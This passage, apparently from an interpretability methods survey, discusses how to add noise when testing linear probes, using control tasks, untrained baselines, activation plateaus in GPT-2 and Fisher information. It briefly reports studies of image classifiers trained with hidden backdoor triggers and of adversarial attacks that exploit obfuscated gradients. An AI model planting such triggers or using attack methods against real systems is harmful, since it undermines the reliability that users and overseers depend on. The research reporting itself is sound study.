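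"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on the 2018 language model ELMo. On its first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on randomly assigned tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Linear probes are therefore the safer choice, but 71.2% on random tags still indicates a lot of memorisation. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered accuracy on the random tags to 64.0%, and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points.

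The second layer scored slightly lower than the first on real tags (96.6%) but had higher selectivity (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there use it as a shortcut.

Later work found weaknesses in control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best way to solve the control task is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. It found that control accuracy also depends on the representation, because it dropped substantially when the representations came from a randomly initialised model. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids using control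 tasks to tune probes. It instead measures how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who has the activations, which accounts for the effort of learning the task as well as the final accuracy.

The most useful control reproduces the shortcut that the researcher suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success from a language model's hidden states. Success rates vary with a state's position in the text, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26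 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

None of these controls involved noise, but it is simple to add by fitting a probe to the control labels and plotting its noise curve next to the concept's. The control curve will probably fall faster, because memorising arbitrary labels for thousands of words tends to require large weights on weak directions, and large weights amplify noise. Selectivity may therefore grow with noise for any concept that has a wider margin than an arbitrary labelling, which is an easy condition to meet. If the control curve stays almost as high as the concept's, however, the noise test is not evidence of anything special about the concept.

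### Properties that the network does not need

A stricter baseline is to probe for a real property that training gave the network no reason to encode. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They then probed for tense on sentences in both tenses, using a nonlinear probe with 200 hidden units.

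One of their encoders gave a probe accuracy of 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs only, and 82.9% after training on the same amount of mixed data. Most of the information the probe detected came from word vectors pretrained by other researchers. When the encoder started from random word vectors instead, accuracy was about 63% in both versions, still above the 50% expected by chance.

Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to test whether a network encodes information irrelevant to its task. The inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the answer depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a letter c into a random half of the strings. The network solved the task perfectly, yet a separate classifier could detect c from its activations with 90.3% accuracy. They also trained the network against an adversary to remove this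 information, but a new classifier still detected c with at least 94.5% accuracy. Networks with smaller hidden layers encoded less of the irrelevant information.

In this experiment the property was random with respect to the task, and the activations had no added noise. The result is still useful for noise tests because it provides a comparison that most of them lack. If a probe for an irrelevant property stays as accurate under noise as the probe for the concept, robustness cannot be evidence that training organised the layer around the concept.

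### Untrained networks

The random-initialisation baseline tests how much of the probe's score comes from the architecture and the input. This baseline can score high. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and obtained 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, only 0.3 points below ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

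An untrained-network baseline also measures how much accuracy a probe can reach before the network is trained, which shuffled labels do not. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) probed a language model for 164 concepts. Median accuracy was 0.50 with shuffled labels, 0.653 in the untrained network and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint. If shuffled labels were the only baseline, the whole rise from 0.50 would be attributed to training, although the untrained network already accounts for about 15 points of it. After the first checkpoint, accuracy hardly changed, but the probes' median margin rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8. Accuracy under noise depends on the margin, so it can keep changing long after clean accuracy has stopped improving.

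An untrained network differs from a trained one in many ways at once, so a gap between them is hard to interpret. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) therefore copied one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer and measured how well a decoder could reconstruct the layer's input from its output. Copying the directions that the trained weights act on (their singular vectors) improved reconstruction in 11 of 13 models. Copying only how strongly the weights act along each direction, or how often the neurons are active, tended to make it worse.

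For a noise test, the scale of the activations is the first property to match between the trained network and the baseline. In the image models that Kutluozen and colleagues examined, randomly initialised versions produced features with 14 to 29 times less total variance than the trained versions. Under fixed-strength noise, this difference alone would make the trained network look more robust.

### Why wide random layers decode almost anything

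Kutluozen and colleagues give a general reason why untrained networks do so well. Imagine every possible random neuron, each of which computes some nonlinear function of the input. A sufficiently smooth target, such as the position of an object, is equal to a weighted average over all these neurons. A random layer of width d contains a sample of d of them, and the weighted average over the sample is a linear readout. Like any sample average, it has an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For k targets the error is at most

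kK²R²/d,

where K limits the output of each random neuron and R grows as the targets become less smooth. With enough neurons, suitable probe weights therefore exist for all k targets, even though the layer has learned nothing about them.

The same construction also bounds the error caused by noise, although the paper does not derive this bound. If the activations have length at most K, isotropic noise of the same length has a variance of at most K²/d in each neuron. The squared length of the readout weights for one target is at most R² on average. The noise therefore adds an expected squared error of at most K²R²/d per target, which also vanishes as the layer gets wider. A sufficiently wide random layer thus allows accurate linear readout of any smooth target, even when the noise has the same length as the activation.

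### Three tests of what dominates a layer

Because factors are so easy to decode, Kutluozen and colleagues test whether a set of known factors accounts for most of a layer's activations. They call a layer a linear world model if its activations are a linear function of the factors plus a small remainder that is uncorrelated with them.

Reverse predictivity fits a linear regression that predicts the whole activation from the factors, and the score is the share of the activation's total variance that the regression explains. For example, a layer might have 100 neurons with equal variance, two of which encode two factors while the other 98 vary for unrelated reasons. An ordinary probe would recover both factors perfectly, but reverse predictivity would be only 0.02. The score cannot exceed the share of variance in the top r principal components, where r is the number of independent factors.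 Dividing by this maximum makes networks easier to compare.

Spectral concentration tests whether the factors lie in the leading directions of variance. It scales the top r principal components to equal variance and averages the share of each component's variance that a linear function of the factors explains. The remaining test, transfer, fits a probe to images in one visual style and evaluates it on images in another style with the same underlying factors.

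In the weight-decay simulation described earlier, the ordinary probe's score (forward R²) was perfect for both networks, but the share of variance explained by the two hidden variables (reverse R²) differed between them. Spectral concentration was less decisive at a width of 1,024, since even an untrained network scored 0.71.

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, with four people and two animals whose 12 position coordinates served as the factors. These are the results for the model's 768-number summary of each image:

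| Measure | Pretrained | Random initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Training clearly added structure, but the positions account for less than a fifth of the variance in the trained features. The pretrained model reached about a third of the ceiling. Five other pretrained transformers also had higher reverse predictivity than their random versions, and results were similar for photographs of faces.

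The first two rows show why the choice of penalty matters in noise tests. A fixed penalty of 1 gave the random network half the score it got when the researchers chose the penalty separately for each network. With 5,000 training images, the fixed penalty acts like training noise with a standard deviation of only 0.014 per neuron, but the random features had so little variance that even this lowered the baseline.

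The paper acknowledges that high scores on its tests do not establish a linear world model. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes on a plain background, the random version of DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the pretrained version only 0.09. A few factors explain most of the pixels in such images, so a network that stays close to its input scores well without learning anything. The comparison can also depend on how the researcher encodes the factors. For two of six pairs of model and benchmark, a different encoding reversed which network scored higher. Low scores do not rule out other kinds of structure either, since the tests undervalue concepts that lie along a curve or in sparse, weak or superposed directions. Transfer was not fully reliable, and a random ResNet-50 transferred better than the pretrained one. The empirical tests cover only vision models.

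### What noise measures instead of separation

Accuracy under isotropic noise is related to reverse predictivity. Let p be the share of a layer's total variance that one two-valued concept accounts for, and let the layer have d neurons. Suppose that the probe points along the concept's direction and that nothing else varies along it. If the noise in each neuron is c times the typical size of an activation there, accuracy is

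Φ(√(pd)/c).

In a layer with 768 neurons and c = 1, a concept with 1% of the variance gives an accuracy of 0.997, and one with 0.1% gives 0.81. Robustness can therefore distinguish a concept that accounts for a substantial part of the activation from one that a probe has to extract from a direction with little variance, which clean accuracy often cannot do.

But width affects apparent robustness as much as the share of variance does. Within the DINOv3 family, Kutluozen and colleagues found that reverse R² fell from 0.257 in the smallest model they tested to 0.169 in the largest, while the width grew from 384 to 1,024. If the variance explained by the 12 positions were divided equally among 12 orthogonal directions, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance at c = 1 would be about 8 in the small model and 14 in the large one. The large model would look more robust even though the positions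 explain less of the variance in its activity.

A large share also does not mean that a concept is separated from other concepts, because reverse predictivity and spectral concentration compare the chosen factors with everything else in the layer, not with one another. In the earlier example, where the sentiment and tense directions are only 10 degrees apart, both neurons are exact linear functions of the two concepts, so both measures equal 1, their maximum.

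Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from noise robustness. *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling* (2025) mixed Gaussian noise into the image representations of a vision-language model and averaged over many tokens to obtain one vector per concept. These vectors were robust to the noise, which the paper presents as evidence that concepts have distributed representations, meaning that each concept is spread over many neurons. A distributed code can still have orthogonal directions, so the two conclusions do not strictly contradict each other.

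### What to report

Reblitz-Richardson's study is a good guide to reporting because it documents several errors caused by its own initial choices. Reblitz-Richardson tracked a probe that distinguishes morally loaded sentences from neutral ones through the early training of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model. The main measure was critical noise, the lowest noise level on a fixed grid at which accuracy falls below 0.6. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this measure as a mixture of margin and redundancy and makes no claim about separation.

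The choice of noise units changed the main result, because an apparent loss of robustness during training was an effect of activation scale. Between training steps 4,000 and 36,000, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 while probe accuracy stayed near 0.95, which made the representation look more fragile. After Reblitz-Richardson scaled each layer by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared activation, critical noise was 13.8 at the start of this period and 15.0 at the end. Typical activation size also differs about eightfold between early and late layers, and scaling reduced the advantage of late layers over early ones from a factor of 7.1 to about 2.

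Reblitz-Richardson recommends RMS units for comparisons across layers and raw units within a layer. But raw units can mislead even within a layer if the comparison involves different networks. In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the model on three sets of texts. Clean probe accuracy was almost identical (0.74 to 0.75), but the model trained on repeated moral statements was the most fragile. Its activations were also about 10% smaller, and measuring noise in RMS units removed about two thirds of the difference in critical noise. A report should give the noise level in both units and the layer's width.

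The split into training and test data, the noise, and the initial weights of any untrained network each need separate seeds. In a harder version of the moral probe, average accuracy first reached 0.70 at training step 4,000 for two data splits and at step 7,000 for two others. Noise seeds matter less for a fixed probe, because its expected accuracy can be calculated from the clean margins, but a refitted probe needs repeated noise draws. Kutluozen and colleagues used five initialisations of the untrained baseline in their main comparisons.

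Intervals should be reported for the difference between two networks or layers, because the claim is usually about that difference. In the fine-tuning experiment, the fragility gap between the model trained on moral statements and the one trained on stories was 0.44 in RMS units, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain. A coarse noise grid can be more misleading than omitting the interval. With only five noise levels, most layers never fell below the threshold and were assigned the maximum value, and scaling by RMS then reversed the order of the models. Calculating fragility exactly from the margins did not reverse the order.

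Each baseline needs its own noise curve, with the same rule for fitting the probe and the same relative noise. The curves answer different objections:

| Baseline | What it would mean if its curve matched the concept's |
|---|---|
| Control task | A probe can read even arbitrary labels with a wide margin |
| Property the network does not need | Robustness does not depend on the network having a use for the concept |
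| Untrained network, same RMS | Width, architecture and input are enough to explain the robustness |

A single threshold is a poor summary for these comparisons. At step 0 of the OLMo-2 run, average clean accuracy was 0.586, and the middle and late layers received the lowest possible critical noise, 0.1. They received that value because they missed the threshold even without noise, so it doesn't measure how quickly noise would degrade the probe's accuracy. Full curves of accuracy against noise, starting at zero noise, show both the clean accuracy and how quickly it falls.

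## Choosing where the noise enters and what shape it has

A researcher can add noise to the input, an earlier layer, the probed layer or the weights, and can make it isotropic or stronger in some directions than in others. These choices determine what a probe's robustness is evidence of.

### Where the noise enters

Noise added at the probed layer tests geometry alone, because no part of the network acts on it before the probe does.

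Noise added at an earlier layer first passes through the layers in between. If it is weak, those layers act on it almost like a matrix J, which contains the derivatives of the probed activation with respect to the earlier one. Isotropic noise with standard deviation s then arrives with covariance s²JJᵀ, and a probe with a weight vector w of length 1 is right with probability

Φ( m / (s‖Jᵀw‖) ).

A high robustness score can therefore mean that the margin m is wide or that the layers in between pass little noise to the probe. To tell these apart, a researcher can run the same input many times with fresh noise and measure the standard deviation of the probe's score. This equals s‖Jᵀw‖, whereas noise added at the probed layer would give s.

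In a transformer, the residual stream carries noise forward unless a later layer cancels it. But activations grow with depth, about eightfold in the language model that Reblitz-Richardson studied. Noise added at an early layer therefore becomes a smaller fraction of the activation even if no later layer cancels it.

If no connections bypass the noisy layer, later layers cannot restore information that the noise has destroyed. They can still make the remaining information easier for a linear probe to decode, so probe accuracy may rise with depth even when noise enters early. Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, tracked information about an object's position through a network trained on noisy camera images, and found that the network learned to preserve this information during training.

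Input noise is a restricted form of activation noise, as Ren, Luo and Li (2026) point out in *APEX*, a study of noise in image classifiers. Weak noise on a 28 × 28 pixel image can move the activations of a 4,096-neuron layer in at most 784 independent directions. A probe that still performs well under this noise may have narrow margins in the remaining directions. Strong input noise can also hide the concept in the image, in which case a low probe score reflects the damaged data and not the layer's geometry.

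Adding independent noise with standard deviation s to each weight feeding a layer produces noise with standard deviation s‖a‖ in each neuron before the nonlinearity, where a is the incoming activation vector. For a single input, this looks like isotropic noise. But one draw of weight noise changes the network for every input in a related way, so a refitted probe can adapt to the change and recover much of the lost accuracy. A fair test therefore keeps the probe fixed and averages its accuracy over many draws. If accuracy stays high, the test shows that the readout tolerates small changes to the network.

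Ren and colleagues compared three of these places. They emptied one image class, moved half of another class's images into it, and trained classifiers on the result. When they added noise after every layer's activation function, predictions shifted steadily from the original class to its duplicate as the noise grew. In a second comparison, networks trained on more random labels changed their predictions under weaker activation noise. Input noise and weight noise showed no consistent pattern in either case. These experiments measured the networks' own predictions rather than a linear probe's, but they suggest that robustness to noise in one place should not be taken as robustness to noise in another.

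### Activation plateaus

Language models suppress small disturbances. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, studied GPT-2 Small, which has a 768-dimensional residual stream. Near the start of the network, they changed the activation at the last token of a ten-token text. They measured how far the predicted next-token probabilities moved using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

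Their first experiment applied random changes to real activations and to synthetic ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Rotating a real activation by up to about 40 degrees hardly changed the output, but the output for synthetic activations began to change immediately. They call the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau.

The second experiment moved real activations either towards another real activation or towards a synthetic one. The output changed sooner when the target was real, which suggested that the model is especially sensitive to meaningful directions. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later found a flaw in this design. Moving from an activation x towards a target t means adding a multiple of t − x, which partly erases x. When they repeated the comparison in the middle of the network,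 on about 2 million tokens, with directions that did not involve x, the difference between real and synthetic directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in the original result on sensitive directions. The correction does not affect the plateaus, because the first experiment compared starting points.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, traced the effect in GPT-2 Large. They moved gradually from the activation of one text to that of another with a different last word. For some pairs of texts, the output stayed almost constant, changed abruptly and then stayed almost constant again. These plateaus were flatter with more layers between the change and the measurement. Holding constant the output of the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus. Doing the same to the attention blocks,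 which move information between tokens, had little effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that such regions become more sharply defined with training and with model size.

A researcher who adds noise at layer 1 and probes layers 5, 10 and 20 will probably find more robustness in the deeper layers, even if all three arrange the concept in the same way. Comparisons between layers should therefore keep the number of layers between noise and probe constant, though they will still be inexact because Shinkle and Heimersheim found that earlier layers sharpen plateaus more.

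Robustness to early noise may even be a sign of overlap. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that a network in superposition has to correct the errors that interference causes. Such a network would suppress small disturbances spread over many concepts but respond to a disturbance concentrated on one.

Two studies from 2026 support parts of this account. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) tested three language models with directions that join the average activations of two matched sets of texts, such as English and Mandarin. Changes along these directions had an effect at much smaller angles than changes along differences between random activations. *Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) then asked whether models respond more to single concept directions than to mixtures of two. It rescaled the directions so that a change of size 1 along either one leaves the plateau,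 and fitted the boundary for mixtures with the equation

|x|^p + |y|^p = 1,

where x and y are the components of the change. If p = 2, mixtures and single directions have the same threshold. The average p was 2.42 for concept directions, with a 95% interval from 2.29 to 2.62, and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three kinds of control. At p = 2.42, an even mixture has to be about 6% larger than a change along one direction, so the effect is real but modest. It is consistent with error correction for overlapping concepts, though it does not prove that the model computes in superposition. A downstream probe could thus be robust because the network manages overlap well.

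### Matching the noise to real activations

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that 20 directions hold 90% of the variance in a layer with 768 dimensions. Isotropic noise has only 2.6% of its squared length in those directions, while noise with the covariance of real activations has 90% there. If both have the same total length, the component in those directions is almost six times as long for the covariance-matched noise.

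In GPT-2 Small, isotropic noise changed the output much less than covariance-matched noise of the same length. This difference had already misled researchers who study sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few feature directions. The approximation errors looked pathological because they disturbed GPT-2 far more than isotropic noise of the same length. Lee and Heimersheim found that covariance-matched noise usually did about as much damage as these errors, although this varied by layer.

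Covariance-matched noise is therefore the better choice for testing how a network handles disturbances. A researcher can produce it by drawing two synthetic activations from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, subtracting one from the other and scaling the difference. Subtracting two randomly chosen real activations also works and avoids estimating the covariance. The mean cancels in both cases, but the mean does matter when synthetic activations replace real ones, as in the first plateau experiment.

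For a test of geometry at the probed layer, matching has a cost. If C is the covariance of the activations and the noise has covariance s²C, the probe's accuracy for one activation is

Φ( m / (s√(wᵀCw)) ).

The square root is the standard deviation of the probe's clean scores. If the activation space is stretched or skewed and the probe is adjusted to match, m and this standard deviation do not change. The result therefore no longer depends on the layer's units or width, or on the angle between concepts.

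Codes A and B from the earlier comparison illustrate this. The target and nuisance directions are orthogonal in code A and have a cosine of 0.8 in code B, where the amplitudes are larger. At s = 1 the accuracies are:

| Noise | Code A | Code B, probe that ignores N | Code B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.841 | 0.964 | 0.863 |
| Covariance-matched | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.741 |

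Matched noise is suitable for judging whether a probe is contaminated, since it correctly ranks the contaminated difference-of-means probe last. But it cannot distinguish an orthogonal code from an overlapping one, so it should not be used as evidence of orthogonal directions.

### Linear Fisher information

Linear Fisher information gives a general rule for which shapes of noise do damage. Let D be the difference between the average activations of two classes, and let C now be the covariance of the activations within each class. This covariance includes added noise and every other source of variation, such as nuisances. The linear Fisher information is

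I = DᵀC⁻¹D.

If the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, the best linear probe has accuracy Φ(√I/2). Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, write the same quantity as a sum over the axes of the noise:

I = Σ ‖D‖² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the noise variance along axis i and θᵢ is the angle between that axis and D. Strong noise does little harm if its axis is almost perpendicular to the signal.

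The example below uses two neurons with class averages at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so D has length 2 and points along the first neuron. The total noise variance is 2 in every row. In the last three rows, 1.9 of it lies along one axis and 0.1 along the other.

| Orientation of the noise | I | Best linear probe | Probe along D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in both directions | 4.0 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Long axis along the signal | 2.1 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
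| Long axis across the signal | 40.0 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Long axis at 45 degrees | 21.1 | 0.989 | 0.841 |

With the same amount of noise, accuracy is 0.766 or 0.999 depending only on the noise's orientation. In the last row, the two neurons share most of their noise, and the best probe uses the second neuron to subtract the shared noise from the first, which a probe that simply follows D cannot do.

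The most damaging noise changes the activations exactly as a change in the concept would. Neuroscientists call such noise information-limiting correlations. If it adds a component εDDᵀ to the noise covariance, information falls from I₀ to I₀/(1 + εI₀), which stays below 1/ε however many neurons there are. For example, if 1,000 neurons with independent noise each contribute 0.04 to the information, the total is 40 and the best probe is right 99.9% of the time. With ε = 0.05, the information falls to 13.3 and accuracy to 96.6%, and accuracy would be only 98.7% even with infinitely many neurons.

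*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (2018) describes one source of this noise. The cortex receives its input from a smaller population of neurons, so averaging over more cortical neurons cannot remove the noise in that input. Input noise in an artificial network can have the same effect. If it makes an object appear slightly to the left, the activations of all the neurons that encode position will shift together.

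It is unclear how much this limits real brains. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (*Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, 2021) recorded about 330 neurons at a time in mouse visual cortex and extrapolated that information would level off at tens of thousands of neurons. Moosavi and colleagues analysed recordings of about 20,000 neurons per mouse and concluded that information keeps growing, because the strongest noise is not aligned closely enough with the signal to stop it.

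Noise already in a layer also affects how robust the layer is to added noise. In *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2016) simulated two populations of 100 neurons with identical average responses and equal information. After they added the same independent noise to both, one retained much more information than the other.

A two-neuron example shows why this matters for disentanglement. D is still (2, 0), and a nuisance causes most of the variation within each class. In the first code, the nuisance lies along D with variance 1, and the variance perpendicular to D is 0.01. In the second, the nuisance lies 5.4 degrees away from D with variance 10, and the variance perpendicular to the nuisance is 0.01. Both codes have I = 4 and a clean accuracy of 0.841. Isotropic noise with s = 0.5 lowers the accuracy of a refitted probe to 0.814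 in the first code and 0.641 in the second.

The second code fails because its probe relies on subtracting a strong nuisance, as the argument that infers separate storage from noise robustness would predict. But in the more robust code, the concept and the nuisance share a single direction, so no linear probe can separate them. Zylberberg and colleagues prove that, for neurons with linear responses, noise along the signal gives the greatest possible robustness for a given amount of initial information. So when two codes have equal clean accuracy, the more robust one may be more entangled.

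### Noise that depends on individual neurons

Isotropic Gaussian noise is unchanged by rotation, and covariance-matched noise rotates with the data, so neither can show whether a concept has its own neurons. Two other kinds of noise are applied to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes changes their effect. One grows with activity, for example with a standard deviation of c times each neuron's activation. (Noise in the brain also grows with activity, since the variance of a neuron's spike count is often roughly equal to its mean.) The other is dropout, which sets each neuron to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. Dropout adds a variance of p/(1 − p) times the squared activation, so p = 0.2 gives the same variance as c = 0.5.

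The four-neuron rotation described earlier shows the difference. The target concept is +1 or −1, and the probe reads either that concept's dedicated neuron or all four mixed neurons with weights of ½. In the mixed code, the result also depends on the three other concepts, which are either strong (+3 or −3) or inactive (0).

| Noise | Own neuron | Mixed, others strong | Mixed, others inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
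| Isotropic, s = 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Proportional to activity, c = 0.5 | 0.977 | 0.775 | 1.000 |
| Dropout, p = 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.782 | 0.999 |

In these accuracies, a score of exactly zero counts as a coin flip. When the other concepts are strong, they produce large activations in the neurons they share with the target in the mixed code, and the noise grows with those activations. When the other concepts are inactive, mixing only spreads the target over four neurons, so losing one does little harm. High accuracy under dropout therefore doesn't prove that concepts have dedicated neurons, and may indicate that they are spread over several.

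These tests are more useful with a rotation control, in which the researcher rotates the activations at random, applies the dropout, rotates them back and runs the same probe. If accuracy differs consistently from accuracy under ordinary dropout, the original neurons matter for this concept. In the table, the sign of the difference still depends on how strong the other concepts are.

The exact distribution of the noise usually matters less. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) shows that if every neuron receives independent noise of the same kind, replacing the Gaussian distribution with another multiplies the Fisher information by a constant. A linear probe that sums over many neurons is even less sensitive to the choice of distribution, because the sum is close to Gaussian. Ren and colleagues found almost identical outputs under strong Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise.

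### Strong noise creates abnormal states

Noise that matches the covariance of real activations can still produce atypical activations. The synthetic activations in the first plateau experiment had the mean and covariance of real ones but no plateau around them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built more realistic activations from sparse-autoencoder features, and these also lacked plateaus.

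Very strong noise removes the influence of the input. Ren and colleagues prove this for networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. With noise of strength σ added after every layer, an activation equals σv + r, where v depends on the noise and the weights but not on the input. Because r stays within a fixed bound, σv dominates as σ grows, and the predictions no longer depend on the input. In their experiments, the distributions of predictions for different images became nearly identical. They had trained networks to misclassify images containing a hidden trigger as a target class. Under strong noise, many of these networks predicted that class almost every time, even without the trigger. The effect was weaker in vision transformers.

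The accuracy of a downstream probe can be misleading in the same way. If strong early noise pushes every activation to the same side of the boundary, the probe predicts the same class for every input. On a dataset in which 80% of examples are positive, it could score 80% without using the input. Balancing the classes avoids this problem, and reporting accuracy for each class reveals it.

Noise can also give a network new information to process. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*, showed four language models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one sentence and asked which one it was. Every model reached about 80% accuracy or more at suitable noise levels, and two Qwen models reached 100%. At the same noise levels, the models still answered more than 95% of simple questions about the sentences'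 topics correctly, so they were not choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question. One model, Qwen3-32B, also showed some ability to tell dropout from Gaussian noise without examples.

Later layers can represent the disturbance itself, so noise does more than weaken the signal in an activation. Both classes should receive the same noise, or a refitted probe could learn to detect the noise instead of the concept. The control questions also suggest capping the strength of noise injected before the probe at the highest level where the network still performs an easy task almost perfectly.

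### Which noise fits which question

| Question | Suitable noise |
|---|---|
| How wide are this probe's margins? | Isotropic, at the probed layer, with the probe fixed |
| How much can a linear readout still recover? | The same noise, with the probe refitted |
| Is the probe contaminated by the layer's ordinary variation? | Covariance-matched, at the probed layer, with the probe fixed |
| Do the layers before the probe suppress disturbances? | Covariance-matched, at an earlier layer, with the number of layers in between held constant |
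| Does the readout survive degraded data? | Noise on the input |
| Does the readout survive small changes to the network? | Noise on the weights, over many draws, with the probe fixed |
| Do individual neurons matter for this concept? | Dropout or activity-dependent noise, with and without a random rotation |
| Does a particular nuisance disturb the probe? | No random noise: vary the nuisance itself |

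## Testing length and direction separately

An activation has a length and a direction, and noise can change one without changing the other. In a wide layer, isotropic noise mostly changes direction, because very little of it lies along the activation. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, noise of length 5 typically turns an activation of length 20 by about 14 degrees and lengthens it by only about 3%. A probe's accuracy under isotropic noise therefore reveals little about what information the length carries, and some researchers treat length and direction separately.

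### Decoupled networks

Each filter in an ordinary image classifier outputs the product w·x of its weights w and a patch of the image x. Liu and colleagues object that a large output can mean either that the patch matches the filter's pattern or simply that the patch vector is long. Their decoupled networks replace the product with

f(w, x) = h(‖w‖, ‖x‖) · g(θ),

where θ is the angle between w and x.

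The idea came from a network that classified handwritten digits and had two neurons in its last hidden layer. When the researchers plotted that layer's activations, each digit formed a narrow wedge pointing away from the origin at its own angle. Activations had greater length when the network was more confident. The researchers concluded that angle represents the differences between classes and length represents the variation within a class.

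Most of their operators leave ‖w‖ out of h, so that every filter counts equally. They differ in how the output depends on the input's length:

| Operator | h | Effect of a longer input |
|---|---|---|
| SphereConv | α | None |
| BallConv | α·min(‖x‖, ρ)/ρ | Output grows until the length reaches ρ |
| TanhConv | α·tanh(‖x‖/ρ) | Similar, but levels off smoothly |
| LinearConv | α‖x‖ | Output grows in proportion |
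| SegConv | Slope α up to ρ, slope β beyond it | Output grows at two different rates |
| LogConv | α·log(1 + ‖x‖) | Output grows ever more slowly |

The angular function g can be the cosine, a linear function of θ, or a squared cosine that keeps the cosine's original sign. The first three operators have bounded outputs, which Liu and colleagues expect to make a network more robust. However, SphereConv amplifies very short inputs to full strength, along with any disturbance in them.

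The accuracy gains are smaller than they first appear. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an ordinary ResNet-32 had an error of 26.69% and the best decoupled version 20.86%. But Liu and colleagues report that a different training algorithm reduced the ordinary network's error to 21.55%, against 20.54% for the best decoupled network. On ImageNet, TanhConv lowered the top-five error, which is the share of images whose correct class is not among the network's five highest-ranked guesses, from 12.10% to 11.10%.

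For robustness, they used adversarial attacks, which choose pixel changes that cause errors, and not random noise. A direct attack uses the gradients of the network under attack, and a transferred attack uses images prepared against a separate ordinary network. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 after normal training:

| Attack | Ordinary | SphereConv | BallConv | TanhConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
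| None | 85.4% | 88.6% | 91.1% | 91.5% |
| Direct, one step | 18.8% | 43.6% | 50.5% | 52.6% |
| Direct, 20 steps | 8.7% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| Transferred, one step | 50.9% | 56.7% | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Transferred, 20 steps | 36.2% | 43.1% | 27.5% | 29.1% |

Decoupling helped greatly against the direct one-step attack but hardly at all against the direct 20-step attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) explains that an attacker who has the network's gradients should do better than one who lacks them, so if a transferred attack works better, the defence may only be making the gradients less useful. For BallConv and TanhConv, the transferred one-step attack was slightly more effective than the direct one, so some of their apparent robustness may come from a weak attack. The clearest gain came when the networks were also trained on one-step attacks. SphereConv then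 kept 35% accuracy under the direct 20-step attack, compared with 8% for the ordinary network.

The operators separate two geometric quantities rather than concepts, so even a real gain would not be evidence of disentangled concepts. Rotation preserves both quantities, so a decoupled network can still spread every concept across all its neurons.

Discarding length can mix concepts that were separate. Suppose sentiment and tense have orthogonal directions and the activation is (a, b), where a is the sentiment component and b is the tense component. An ordinary neuron with weights (1, 0) outputs a, whatever b is. A SphereConv neuron with the same weights, α = 1 and the cosine function outputs a/√(a² + b²). For a = 1, this is 1 when b = 0 and 0.32 when b = 3, so the readout of sentiment depends on tense.

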